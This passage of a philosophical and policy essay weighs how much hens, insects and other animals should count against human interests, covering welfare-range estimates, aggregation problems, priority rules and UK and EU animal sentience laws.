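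The number of animals affected matters more when the cost is fixed. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites an estimate that each dollar spent persuading companies to stop using caged eggs affects between 9 and 120 hens for a year. At the low end, the threshold is about 1 in 225,000 for a donor who counts only that dollar. But keeping nine hens out of cages costs farmers and shoppers another $43 a year, and including that cost raises the threshold to about 1 in 5,100.

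### How secure is the hen's gain?

Different experts might produce quite different estimates of hens' pain. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists redid four of Welfare Footprint's estimates, two for laying hens and two for chickens raised for meat. All three used the same references as the original, but a value within one scientist's range of uncertainty often fell outside another's. Welfare Footprint's figures were mostly on the low side, which fits its stated aim of producing minimum estimates. However, the scientists did not compare cages with aviaries, so they could not rule out a bias in favour of reform.

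Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *The pain echo chamber*, argue that barren surroundings make pain worse, which would mean the estimates for cages are too low. However, Our World in Data reports that cage-free hens may break their keel bones more often, because they have room to crash into things, though recent studies dispute this. More hens may also die on farms new to cage-free housing, but this difference disappears as farmers gain experience. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the evidence, expected a similar rise in deaths during the American transition to cage-free housing. It also found experiments in which hens gave up a lot to nest, perch or move around, but it was not confident in the experiments' quality.

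These doubts would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the true gain were only a tenth as big, the threshold for a 50-cent increase would rise to 1 in 200, and a weight of 0.24 would still be 48 times as large as that threshold.

The price of a year of healthy human life could change the result more easily. Suppose a shopper would otherwise give the money to a health charity that can add such a year for $100, an invented figure. The 19 cents a dozen could then add 47,500 human years per million hens. The threshold would be almost one half, so a hen with a weight of 0.24 would fall short. This is a good reason for that shopper to buy the cheaper eggs, but only if the savings go to the charity.

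### Estimating a hen's welfare range

*Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives the most detailed figures for welfare ranges and covers eleven farmed species. Rethink Priorities defines a welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states an individual can experience. For humans, it sets the best state at the average welfare of someone in full health, which is lower than ecstasy.

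Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers began with theories about what feelings are for. Pleasure and pain might tell an animal what is good or bad for it, help it choose between options, or help it learn. If so, animals with richer versions of these abilities may also have more intense feelings. The researchers searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might indicate this, such as reversal learning, the ability to drop a rewarded behaviour and switch to another. They recorded which traits each species had and combined the results in several models, using simulations to reflect the uncertainty.

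The researchers then partly adjusted for how fast each species can see a light flicker, because some animals may have more moments of experience per second than humans. They also adjusted for the chance that a species is not sentient. The table combines some of their results with probabilities from the project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. A human's welfare range is 1.

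| Species | Average probability of sentience | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.45 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.47 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.45 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Crabs | 0.43 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 |

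The last three columns already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count the same doubt twice. A hen's weight before any status discount would be 0.332 on the median estimate, compared with 0.24 in the example.

The high estimate for chickens is more than 400 times the low one, but even the low estimate of 0.002 is twice the threshold for paying an extra dollar a dozen. It falls below the threshold only for the $2.50 price gap. Someone who rejects status discounts can therefore be extremely unsure about a hen's welfare range and still know which eggs to buy. For carp, bees, salmon and crabs, the low estimate rounds to zero, so uncertainty about their welfare ranges can matter much more.

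The estimates compare how intense experiences can be at a given moment. They do not imply that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer than chickens. An animal with half a human's welfare range and a ten-year lifespan has one sixteenth the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. But the comparison at a given moment is the relevant one for cages, because the reform changes how a hen feels while she is alive.

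### Objections to the estimates

Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. People who also value achievement or friendship for its own sake might think humans have more to gain and lose. Rethink Priorities replies that rejecting hedonism might reduce its figures for animals by about two-thirds, but not much more, because pleasure and pain are very important on most other theories too. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, so anyone who wants a status discount has to apply it separately.

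The scoring is crude. A chicken and a human both count as having parental care, although the care they give is very different. Rethink Priorities accepts this criticism, but says a finer scale would probably bring in assumptions that favour humans. It also found few studies showing that an animal *lacked* a trait, which may have made the estimates too high. It calls this a good objection and thinks cutting the estimates by 25 to 50 percent might be reasonable, but not by 90 percent. Fischer agrees with critics that bees probably don't have a wider welfare range than salmon. He left the estimates unchanged because they overlap heavily and he had no principled way to correct them.

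Some people would rather weigh animals by neuron count. Sebo uses an ant to show how much the choice of method can matter. If an ant has a 40 percent chance of being sentient and a human has about 400,000 times as many neurons, this method gives the ant a millionth of a human's weight, so its life is worth $10 if a human's is worth $10 million. If every being with a real chance of sentience counts equally, the ant's life is also worth $10 million. Sebo calls both views deliberately simplistic. Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts little weight, and points out that some ways of using them would raise its estimates for invertebrates.

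The most serious problem with Rethink Priorities' estimates is that nobody can check them. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it has no independent test of the figures and describes them as placeholders. Traits such as reversal learning may show how clever an animal is without showing how intensely it feels pain, and adding more traits won't help if none of them tracks intensity. But this is no reason to assume that hens feel less than the estimates suggest, since they might feel more.

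Suppose we accept nearly all of a critic's objections. We cut the median estimate for chickens by two-thirds to account for rejecting hedonism, halve the result for the missing evidence, and lower the probability of sentience to 30 percent, the lowest figure Rethink Priorities considers defensible. The hen's weight falls to about 0.019, which is still 38 times the weight needed to justify paying 50 cents more.

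The numbers can also seem absurdly high. With a weight of 0.24 and no status discount, keeping one hen out of a cage for a year is worth $6,000, or $240 per dozen eggs. Hardly anyone would pay that, and some people will conclude that the estimates must be wrong. Rethink Priorities replies that our intuitions about animals may be unreliable, and that a strange practical result could come from any of the assumptions behind it, such as the $250,000 value of a human year. People could also spare hens from cages without paying $240 a dozen, by eating something other than eggs.

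### Four ways to set a minimum

The threshold shows how much weight would change a decision, but it does not oblige anyone to give that much. A minimum could impose that obligation by setting a lowest permitted weight for each animal's interests or by reserving a share of resources for animals. It could instead require people to prevent harm when doing so involves little sacrifice, or to examine the effects on animals before deciding.

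Suppose a government declares that no animal with a realistic chance of sentience may count for less than a thousandth of a human. On the figures above, it would have to end cages if doing so cost less than a dollar per dozen eggs. A floor also limits the effect of combining several discounts. If someone gives hens a 10 percent chance of sentience, a welfare range of 0.05 and a twentyfold status discount, a hen's weight is 1 in 4,000, too low to justify paying 50 cents more per dozen. The floor would raise that weight to 1 in 1,000, which is enough.

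But people who want to keep cages can argue for a lower floor, since there is no obvious number at which to set it. They can also accept the floor and claim that hens gain almost nothing from an aviary. On the other hand, a fixed weight that seems modest for a hen could become very demanding when applied to animals that exist in enormous numbers.

Reserving a share of resources avoids that problem because it limits the total. Sebo worries that if most of the world's welfare belongs to nonhumans, distributing benefits in proportion would leave too little for basic human needs. He allows that people may have to put humans first to some degree to keep helping others. A reserved share would allow for this and still guarantee animals something. One percent of a $2.28 carton is about 2.3 cents, which would cover the extra production cost for roughly one hen in eight. The share can make no real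 difference to animals if farmers spend it on things they would have bought anyway, such as vaccines that keep hens laying, or if the government spreads it over so many animals that none benefits noticeably.

Sebo's case of the drowning fawn supports a duty to prevent unnecessary harm when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. John and Sebo are wary of case-by-case calculation because of a lack of information, which is also a reason to prefer a simple rule like this one. A household that buys a dozen eggs a week would pay about $10 more a year if each dozen cost 19 cents more, or $52 if each cost a dollar more. Most households could pay the $10 without giving up anything significant. Some people propose a similar rule for AI systems.

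The word "significant" is the weak point because the person who has to pay usually decides what it means. A farmer facing a bill of $40 per bird can call the cost significant even if each customer would barely notice it. Small costs can add up, so a household that has already paid more for eggs and milk may refuse to pay more for pork. Under the rule, the amount of good a larger sacrifice would do also makes no difference. If a reform cost every household $500 a year, the rule would not require it, no matter how many animals it spared.

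The duty to examine effects requires the least agreement in advance. Before choosing its housing, an egg company would have to find out how many hens the decision affects, how much pain each system causes and what the alternatives cost. Sebo describes two ways to handle other considerations, such as special obligations to humans. The company could build them into the assessment, or first estimate the effects on everyone and add the other considerations when it decides. The second method makes it easier to see how far the company has discounted the hens.

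The duty to examine does not by itself guarantee minimum consideration. The company could carefully record 275 hours of disabling pain per hen, note that preventing it would cost 19 cents per dozen eggs, and still keep every hen caged. The duty would be harder to evade if the company also had to publish the highest cost at which it would give up cages. Outsiders could then divide that cost by the hen's gain to calculate how much weight the company gives her.

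## Does a small weight stay small when the numbers are very large?

A moral weight too small to justify freeing one hen from a cage can still add up to a great deal if enough animals have it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use insects to show how, starting from two assumptions. The first is that the moral concern people owe a being is proportional to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. They think classical utilitarians and others commonly accept something like the first assumption, and that the second is not unreasonable scientifically.

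The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, or ten billion billion. If each counts for a millionth of a human, together they count for as much as ten trillion (10¹³) humans, more than a thousand times the human population of about 8.3 billion. The table shows the results for smaller weights.

| Weight of one insect | All insects, in human equivalents | Compared with all humans |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 10 trillion | about 1,200 times as much |
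| One millionth, with a 10% chance of being sentient | 1 trillion | about 120 times as much |
| One billionth | 10 billion | about 1.2 times as much |
| One trillionth | 10 million | about 0.1% as much |

A trillionth of a person's moral weight made no difference to the shopper's choice of eggs, but if every insect had that weight, all insects together would count for more than all the people in London.

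These totals can mislead, because no decision affects every insect. Whether an action is worthwhile depends on how many animals it affects and how much each one gains. Sebo reports that people kill quadrillions of insects a year with insecticides. Suppose a new insecticide would spare a quadrillion insects one minute of suffering each, and that the minute is as bad for an insect as a healthy minute is good. At a weight of a millionth, the change is worth about 1,900 years of healthy human life, or $475 million at $250,000 a year. At a weight of a trillionth, it is worth $475. A benefit of $475 million might well change what farmers spray, but a benefit of $475 would not.

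Large numbers can push minimum consideration to extreme conclusions, but mainly when people can do a lot for a vast number of animals or have to decide which populations should exist.

### The charge against Birch and Sebo

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Birch and Sebo both offer premises with radical consequences and then draw moderate conclusions.

Birch holds that people should take proportionate precautions against causing suffering, and he would let citizens' panels decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why such a panel should consist of humans speaking mostly for humans. It could instead represent each species according to its population, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects have a 10 percent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, the panel would have about a hundred times as many representatives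 for insects as for humans.

An ordinary human panel would never agree to raze London to prevent the insect deaths that occur there each year. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why not, since London has far more animals than people. They imagine a visitor from space who must use Birch's principles to balance the interests of every possibly sentient being on Earth, and they doubt that the visitor would give humans as much priority as the panel would.

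Birch has a better answer about London than Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest. His first test of proportionality requires a measure to be compatible with human rights, which rules out destroying people's homes however many insects are at stake. He also asks people not to cause gratuitous suffering, which is different from asking them to minimise total suffering. He excludes bacteria from his conclusion, and they quote his remark that "a free choice between the dog and its bacteria" would be morally beyond the pale.

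But the charge exposes a gap in his account. It doesn't explain how much more precaution people owe to a trillion insects than to a thousand, and the test that protects Londoners refers only to human rights. A critic can fairly ask what justifies protecting humans in this way but not insects.

The charge fits Sebo better, because he explicitly considers adding up welfare across individuals. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, his book *The Moral Circle* (2025) treats four views as having a real chance of being true:

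- Insects, AI systems and perhaps microbes matter for their own sake.
- Every being that matters has an equal stake in life, so the best possible ant life counts for as much as the best possible elephant life.
- Welfare adds up across individuals.
- Equal interests count equally, whatever the species and however far in the future.

Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either a human stranger or two ants. If all four views are true, it seems you should save the ants. If microbes matter equally too, taking antibiotics looks monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that each view could have a real chance of being true even if the combination does not. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, for example, the chance that all four were true would be only about 6 percent. But a 6 percent chance that ten million ants count for as much as ten million people still gives the ants an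 expected weight of over 600,000 people.

Sebo limits his conclusion because people often know more about how to help nearby humans, are better able to do so, and have special duties to some of them. People also need to look after themselves to keep helping others. He describes humanity as still at an early stage of its "education and development", with both a right and a duty to put itself first to some extent. For now he favours policies that benefit both humans and nonhumans, such as ending factory farming. He thinks that if humans could one day sustainably devote most of their resources to nonhumans, they might have a duty to do so.

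Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are not satisfied with this. They ask why humans should assume they may meet their own needs if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh human interests. They compare Sebo's advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often, and wonder whether Sebo is partly trying to avoid alienating his readers.

Sebo had addressed the numbers before this criticism appeared. In Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), a January interview, he grants that his argument may require giving at least minimal consideration to an overwhelming number of beings. He says people should accept this and can develop sustainable ways to give that consideration. Cities could install glass that saves energy and stops birds from crashing into it, or build wildlife corridors that prevent collisions with cars. Someone who finds an insect trapped indoors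 could carry it outside.

Those examples show that people can start considering more animals without giving up much. They don't answer the slave-owner comparison, because none of them requires humans to lose something important for the sake of insects. Sebo's advice to rely on rules instead of case-by-case calculation doesn't answer it either, since someone who cares only about total welfare would still need to show that rules favouring humans produce the most welfare.

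Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain common principles would take away humanity's usual priority, but they do not claim that humans should give way to insects. One of them is tempted to accept the loss of priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that leads to it. In the comments on a post introducing their draft, Schwitzgebel saw a case for a "principled Burkean conservativism", named after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted sweeping change. This view would avoid damaging things that are already good, but anyone who adopts it still has to say for whom they are good.

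### Accepting that insects could come first

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) works out what follows if classical utilitarianism is true. The title is a pun on a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a world has a million people with a million units of pleasure each. Most people would prefer a world with two million people who have 999,999 units each, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we eventually reach a world with an enormous number of people who have one unit each, and far more total pleasure than the original world. Many people find it repugnant to prefer that world to the original.

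Sebo replaces the enormous population of people with ants. If the ants would experience more total pleasure than a human population, utilitarianism implies that people should create the ants instead, other things being equal. He thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. People who find it absurd may be reacting out of self-interest, prejudice against other species or an inability to grasp large numbers. Parfit's first step helps Sebo's case because it is easy to accept and the later steps look just like it.

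Schwitzgebel (2025) offers a case that is harder to accept, quoting a passage from a novel about the yayfly, an invented insect. A character suggests simulating a yayfly's mind on a computer and multiplying the intensity of its pleasure by a trillion, four times over, which would offset all the suffering there has ever been. Schwitzgebel remarks that by utilitarian standards, whoever did this would surpass every saint in history. If that seems ridiculous, it is a reason to doubt that adding up pleasure is all there is to morality.

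Sebo assumes utilitarianism for simplicity, though he thinks most people should combine it with other moral ideas in practice. But he argues that a similar question about small numbers of large animals and large numbers of small ones arises for any theory that includes a duty to help others or not to harm them.

Sebo also gives practical reasons for utilitarians not to put insects first yet, two of which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report. Many insects die very young, so it may be hard to ensure that their lives contain more pleasure than pain, especially without humans to look after them. And if humans survive long enough to settle the galaxy, they could create far more happy small beings than Earth can hold. Sebo admits that "what saves utilitarians from one surprising conclusion might be another surprising conclusion". On this view, humans have priority only because of what they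 might do for others, and they could lose that priority later.

People can reject the rebugnant conclusion and still face the calculation about insects. Someone may deny that there is any moral reason to create happy beings, including the extra ants and the simulated yayfly. But the insects that farmers poison already exist, so that denial doesn't make their pain matter less.

Accepting the conclusion gives nonhumans more than enough weight to change decisions, but the consideration they receive is then no longer minimal. Someone who agreed that an insect might count for a millionth as much as a human would have unknowingly agreed to put insects first. Uncertainty about whether insects' lives are good or bad would limit the practical effect for a while. Draining a marsh may spare insects suffering if most of their lives are bad, or destroy a great deal of happiness if most are good. Someone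 who doesn't know which is true can't use the number of insects to decide whether to drain the marsh.

### Ignoring very small chances

Some large totals depend on beings that almost certainly feel nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10³⁰ microbes, that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, and that each would count for a billionth of a human if sentient. Multiplying these gives a trillion human equivalents, about 120 times the human population. Sebo calls this kind of result Pascal's bugging, after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should control what people do.

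One solution is to treat any chance of sentience below a certain level as zero. Sebo says that people who think they may ignore negligible risks could leave out beings with only a negligible chance of being sentient. This matches how people treat antibiotics. Patients with pneumonia take them without worrying about the bacteria, and nobody thinks they should do a calculation first. Ignoring such small chances would also support Sebo's claim that he need not devote his life to the microbes in his body, for which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find no reason in his book.

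The rule has trouble when small risks add up. Suppose a factory's smoke gives each of a billion people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. If the factory's owners may ignore any chance that small, they can ignore the smoke, although it will probably kill about a hundred people. A defender can reply that the owners should consider the chance that *somebody* dies, which is close to 100%. Microbes are different because probably either all of them are sentient or none are, so adding more of them doesn't make it more likely that any of them suffers.

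That reply seems good enough for microbes, but the cut-off can cause sudden changes in how much other organisms count. Nematodes are tiny worms with only a few hundred neurons each, and Sebo gives them a low but nonzero chance of being sentient. He cites an estimate that they have more neurons in total than any other kind of animal. If the cut-off is one in a thousand, a single experiment that raised their estimated chance of sentience from one in 1,100 to one in 900 could take them from counting for nothing to outweighing every other concern.

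Under this rule, hens keep all the weight they had because they are very likely to be sentient. But the rule does not keep the combined weight of insects small. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's calculation assumes a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, a hundred times the cut-off of one in a thousand. The calculation would be even stronger if insects were certainly sentient, because a weight of a millionth would then reflect how little they feel, and the rule excludes only small chances.

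The rule also would not exclude every case involving AI. Sebo thinks people could create many more artificial beings than biological ones. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine humans working as janitors on a planet covered in server farms that have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. If each mind would count as much as a human, that chance has the same expected value as a trillion humans, and 1 percent is too large to dismiss.

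### Putting humans first except in ties

A more drastic rule gives humans absolute priority. Nonhumans would count, but their interests could decide a case only when human interests were exactly balanced, so no number of insects could outweigh one person.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a case that makes human priority attractive. A runaway trolley will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people, yet hardly anyone would let the neighbour die. Human priority explains why, and it fits the study in which almost all adults chose one person over 100 dogs.

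Under the same rule, the owner of the swimming pool should let the fawn drown if saving it meant getting one sleeve wet, because keeping a sleeve dry is a human interest, however trivial, and no human interest favors saving the fawn. The rule would also forbid spending one cent to get a million hens out of their cages. Human interests are almost never exactly tied, so the rule again gives nonhumans negligible weight.

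A softer version gives priority only to serious human interests, such as staying alive. Saving the neighbour still comes before saving the ants, but protecting a sleeve is too minor an interest to come before saving the fawn. This version is much closer to what most people seem to believe, and it gives nonhumans enough weight to affect some decisions.

Even the softer version needs limits, because nearly any money people spend on animals could instead reduce some human's risk of death. The 19 cents a dozen it costs to produce cage-free eggs could pay for safer roads. If saving human lives always comes first, no money could go to hens until further spending could no longer make roads safer. To avoid this, the priority has to apply only when an action puts a person at substantial risk. People already accept tiny risks to human life for much less important reasons, such as getting home faster.

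Someone might justify giving humans priority over other animals by pointing to people's richer minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that future AI systems or engineered beings might have richer minds than ours, and would then deserve the same priority over us. They find it suspiciously self-serving to draw a line between humans and other animals but no further line above humans.

### Special duties to one's own species

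Another way to favour humans is to say, as many participants in the studies by Caviola and colleagues did, that every species should put its own members first. Few people would blame a father for saving his daughter instead of two strangers, and he needn't think she is worth more than they are.

Sebo accepts special duties to family and to people nearby, but rejects the idea that humans matter more than nonhumans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong designed their case of the two ants to test this position. The human on the track is a stranger from another country with no special tie to you, and the ants might come from your own yard. If special duties depend on real relationships, you have no special duty to prefer the stranger. If belonging to the same species is enough to create such a duty, anyone who defends it has to explain why belonging to the same race is not enough.

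Ordinary loyalty might multiply the importance of a human's interests by ten or a hundred, but large enough numbers of animals can outweigh any fixed multiple. The table shows how different multiples would change the results for the insects and for a caged hen, using a weight of a millionth for an insect and 0.24 for a hen.

| Extra weight for being human | All insects, compared with all humans | Most worth paying per dozen for cage-free eggs |
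|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,200 times as much | $240 |
| 100 times | about 12 times as much | $2.40 |
| 1,000 times | about 1.2 times as much | 24 cents |
| 10,000 times | about an eighth as much | 2.4 cents |

Humans would need to count about 1,200 times more for their total weight to match that of insects. At that multiple, getting hens out of cages would be worth 20 cents per dozen eggs, barely more than the 19 cents it costs. A multiple of 10,000 would put humans comfortably ahead of insects, but getting hens out of cages would then be worth less than it costs. So a general preference for humans that is strong enough to keep insects from outweighing them also nearly eliminates the case for getting hens out of cages.

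The close match between 20 cents and 19 cents is a coincidence. If insects have only a 10 percent chance of being sentient, a multiple of about 120 is enough, and cage-free eggs would still be worth $2 more a dozen. Someone who believes in graded status could also discount insects much more heavily than birds, as Kagan's ranking allows. But nobody has an independent way to calculate those discounts, and it would be easy to pick the ones that gave the desired answer.

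If loyalty to humans applies only to helping, hens are in a better position than the table implies. A father may feed his daughter before other children, but he may not steal their lunch for her. Similarly, people might have a duty to help humans before wild insects without having any right to cage hens for cheaper eggs. Sebo adds in Examining Ethics that breeding animals arguably gives people a special responsibility to care for them, because the animals depend on the people who brought them into existence. Farmers and their customers also have a closer relationship with hens than with most ants, which counts in the hens' favor if relationships matter.

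### Limits on adding up small harms

The insect calculation depends on the assumption that a great many tiny interests can add up to something more important than a human life. Many people reject this even when everyone involved is human. Suppose a doctor can either save one patient's life or cure a billion people's mild headaches. It seems right to save the patient, however many people have headaches. Philosophers call the underlying principle limited aggregation. On one version, harms to different individuals can together outweigh a harm to one person only if each is serious enough to be compared with it.

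At a weight of one millionth, a week of suffering for an insect counts the same as about 0.6 seconds of equally bad suffering for a human. That is far less serious than a neighbour's death, so under this rule no number of ants could justify letting the neighbour die. The rule therefore gives the answer most people want in the trolley case while still giving ants some weight.

The case for hens is much stronger. At a weight of 0.24, the five weeks that each hen gains from an aviary are worth more than eight days of human life, while people give up about ten minutes per hen. The gain to a single hen therefore outweighs the human loss, without adding up gains across hens.

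Insects could still affect some decisions. At $250,000 for a year of life, 0.6 seconds is worth about half a cent. If better conditions on insect farms would spare a trillion insects a week of suffering each and cost a hundred million shoppers one cent each, the harm to each insect would be similar in size to the harm to each shopper. The harms could then be added up, and the insects' interests would easily outweigh the shoppers'. But if one farmer had to pay the entire million dollars and was ruined, her interests would outweigh the insects', because ruin is far worse than anything that happens to any one of them. A government could prevent her ruin by compensating her and spreading the cost among taxpayers.

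The principle would allow someone to boil a trillion ants alive to spare one person a broken finger, even though the ants would together count for a million people if each had a millionth of a person's weight. Anyone who thinks that ants feel even a little should hesitate to accept this. Some versions of the principle might allow very large numbers to outweigh a moderate injury, but a defender then has to specify how large the numbers must be and which injuries are moderate.

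A deeper problem resembles Parfit's series of populations. Most people would rather let one person suffer terribly than let a thousand people suffer almost as badly. They would also rather let those thousand suffer than let a million suffer slightly less. Repeated often enough, these steps imply that it is better to let one person suffer terribly than to let a vast number of beings each feel a fraction of a second of mild discomfort. Someone who believes in limited aggregation has to reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. Both are uncomfortable because the harms on either side of each step are so similar.

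Even so, this seems to be the most promising way to keep minimum consideration modest. It stops insects from taking priority over human lives, but gives hens enough weight to change what people buy and what the law allows. It is also based on cases involving only humans, so it wasn't invented just to avoid putting insects first. Utilitarians will reject it, and the insect calculation remains a serious challenge for them.

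### A cap on resources for nonhumans

Some people may accept all the calculations and still think there is a limit to how much humans have to give up. A cap would reserve a fixed share of resources for nonhumans and require nothing more, however many nonhumans there were. People often treat charity this way. A nurse who gives a tenth of her income to hospitals abroad has done a lot, and few people would tell her to give until she was as poor as the patients. Sebo's view that humans need to take care of themselves to keep helping others supports a limit of this kind, at least for now.

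One percent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion is over $1 trillion a year. At $4.75 per hen, that could cover the extra cost of cage-free production for more than 200 billion hens, many times the number that farmers keep. A 1 percent cap would therefore not affect the case for cage-free eggs, but it would keep people from having to give up everything they own for the sake of insects.

A cap works badly as a limit on duties not to cause harm. Suppose a chicken company reaches its limit in June, after spending 1 percent of its revenue on better housing. It would be strange if its workers could then stop stunning birds before slaughter. Similarly, the nurse's donations don't entitle her to rob her patients. A cap is more plausible if it covers only what people do to help animals, with a separate rule against treating them cruelly.

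The cap would protect only humans from being outweighed by insects, so people would also have to decide how to divide the money among nonhumans. If they divided it by total weight, insects would get almost all of it. Suppose the world keeps 8 billion laying hens, each with a weight of 0.24. Together the hens would count for about one five-thousandth as much as the insects, so they would receive around $190 million of the $1 trillion, enough to help about one hen in 200.

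It would make more sense to spend the money wherever it does the most good per dollar. At the moment, that could well mean spending it on hens, because scientists have measured what a hen gains by leaving her cage, and nobody knows nearly as much about improving an ant's life.

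## What have laws that require consideration of animals changed?

Several governments have written something like minimum consideration into law without first agreeing on how much a hen or an ant counts. The mildest of these laws only require officials to consider animals. Others forbid people to make an animal suffer without a good enough reason. Germany's ban on killing male chicks went further and made the egg industry change its methods.

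### Duties to pay regard

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which took effect in 2009, recognises animals as sentient beings. It requires the EU and its member states to "pay full regard" to animals' welfare when they make policy on farming, fishing, transport, research and a few other subjects. They must also respect national customs involving religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, so member states can still allow bullfighting.

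Article 13 has been most useful to governments that already wanted to act. The Belgian region of Flanders required slaughterhouses to stun animals even for religious slaughter, and Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the rule. The EU's Court of Justice cited Article 13 when it ruled for Flanders in 2020. But the article did not oblige Flanders to pass the rule, and countries that allow slaughter without stunning do not break the treaty.

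The legal requirement to consider animals has done less to make reluctant governments act. In 2021, after almost 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised to propose a ban. The proposal was expected by the end of 2023 but had not arrived by then, according to The Brussels Times' *From the President's garden to the factory cage*. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that the EU still had about 135 million hens in cages in 2025, over a third of its flock.

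After leaving the EU, Britain replaced the EU duty with one of its own. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may examine any UK government policy and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animals' welfare. The Act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and lobsters. Ministers must reply to each report but don't have to follow it. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

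This is the same duty to examine effects, but it applies to ministers instead of an egg company. It doesn't specify how much the effects should matter. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Animals as sentient beings* points out that the word "due" requires a judgement about how much attention animals deserve. Steven McCulloch argued in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch (AWB0041)* that proper regard requires assessing how a policy affects animals and then weighing those effects against human interests. The Act requires the committee to check whether ministers considered animals, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh the effects.

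By April 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee had listed ten reports, on subjects ranging from dangerous dogs to online safety. Its report on the enforcement of animal welfare law made sixteen recommendations. The UK Government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025) rejected the two that would have changed the system most, a central enforcement body and a minimum budget for enforcement. It said a new body would be costly and slow to set up. It also declined to create a single place for the public to report offences. It promised to audit local authorities and publish better data, but some of that work had already begun.

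The Animal Sentience Committee's report on lead ammunition, which poisons birds and other wildlife, came too late to affect the main decision. The government announced restrictions in June 2025, and the committee reported in March 2026. The UK Government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026) mostly "notes" the committee's views. The restrictions should prevent a lot of suffering, but officials started work on them in 2021, before the Act existed.

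In its report on glue traps, the committee asked for a ban on sales across the UK. These traps hold a mouse or rat by its feet, sometimes until it dies. Parliament had already banned most uses of them in England, but shops could still sell them. In its *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026), the UK Government saw merit in the idea, said it was "being considered", and proposed to wait to see how a new Scottish ban worked. The response appeared almost six months after the report, although ministers are meant to answer within three. Parliamentary recesses may explain some of the delay.

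A policy can satisfy a requirement to consider animals' welfare and still kill many of them. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee found the government had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on culling deer and grey squirrels. The committee asked only for a review of whether the shooters were competent.

No minister reversed a decision in these replies because of the committee. The committee may have more influence than the replies suggest, since a department that expects scrutiny might think about animals earlier and never need correcting. But it can't force the government to follow its advice. It sometimes gives its opinion in a letter, such as Meredith and Hawkins (2026) on how the law defines animals, and the government doesn't have to answer letters. The barrister Paul Fuller, in *Advancing the legal rights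 of animals, as sentient beings*, calls the Act a real advance but "practically modest", because animals remain property and nobody can sue on their behalf.

### Bans on unnecessary suffering

The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime, punishable by imprisonment, to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. A court considers whether the accused could reasonably have avoided the suffering, whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. The law therefore requires people to weigh an animal's suffering against the purpose of their conduct.

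Judges have occasionally used this test to rule against ordinary farming practices. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), an English court held that sawing the horns off adult cattle was cruel, even though the practice was customary in some areas and made the animals more valuable. The judges did not think profit alone made the pain necessary.

More often, specific regulations determine what is allowed before a court can consider it. British slaughterhouses commonly stun pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which makes the pigs panic and struggle to breathe before they lose consciousness. In 2003, the government's farm welfare advisers recommended ending this practice. But the slaughter regulations allow it, so the general ban on unnecessary suffering has not stopped it.

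In October 2026 the government proposed phasing out carbon dioxide stunning of pigs in favour of argon gas or automated electrical stunning. *New plans to end carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to prevent suffering* (2026), from Defra, the department responsible for farming, quotes the chair of its Animal Welfare Committee, who calls the practice "ethically unacceptable" when humane, legal alternatives exist. If the plan goes ahead, a rule aimed at this method will have taken more than twenty years.

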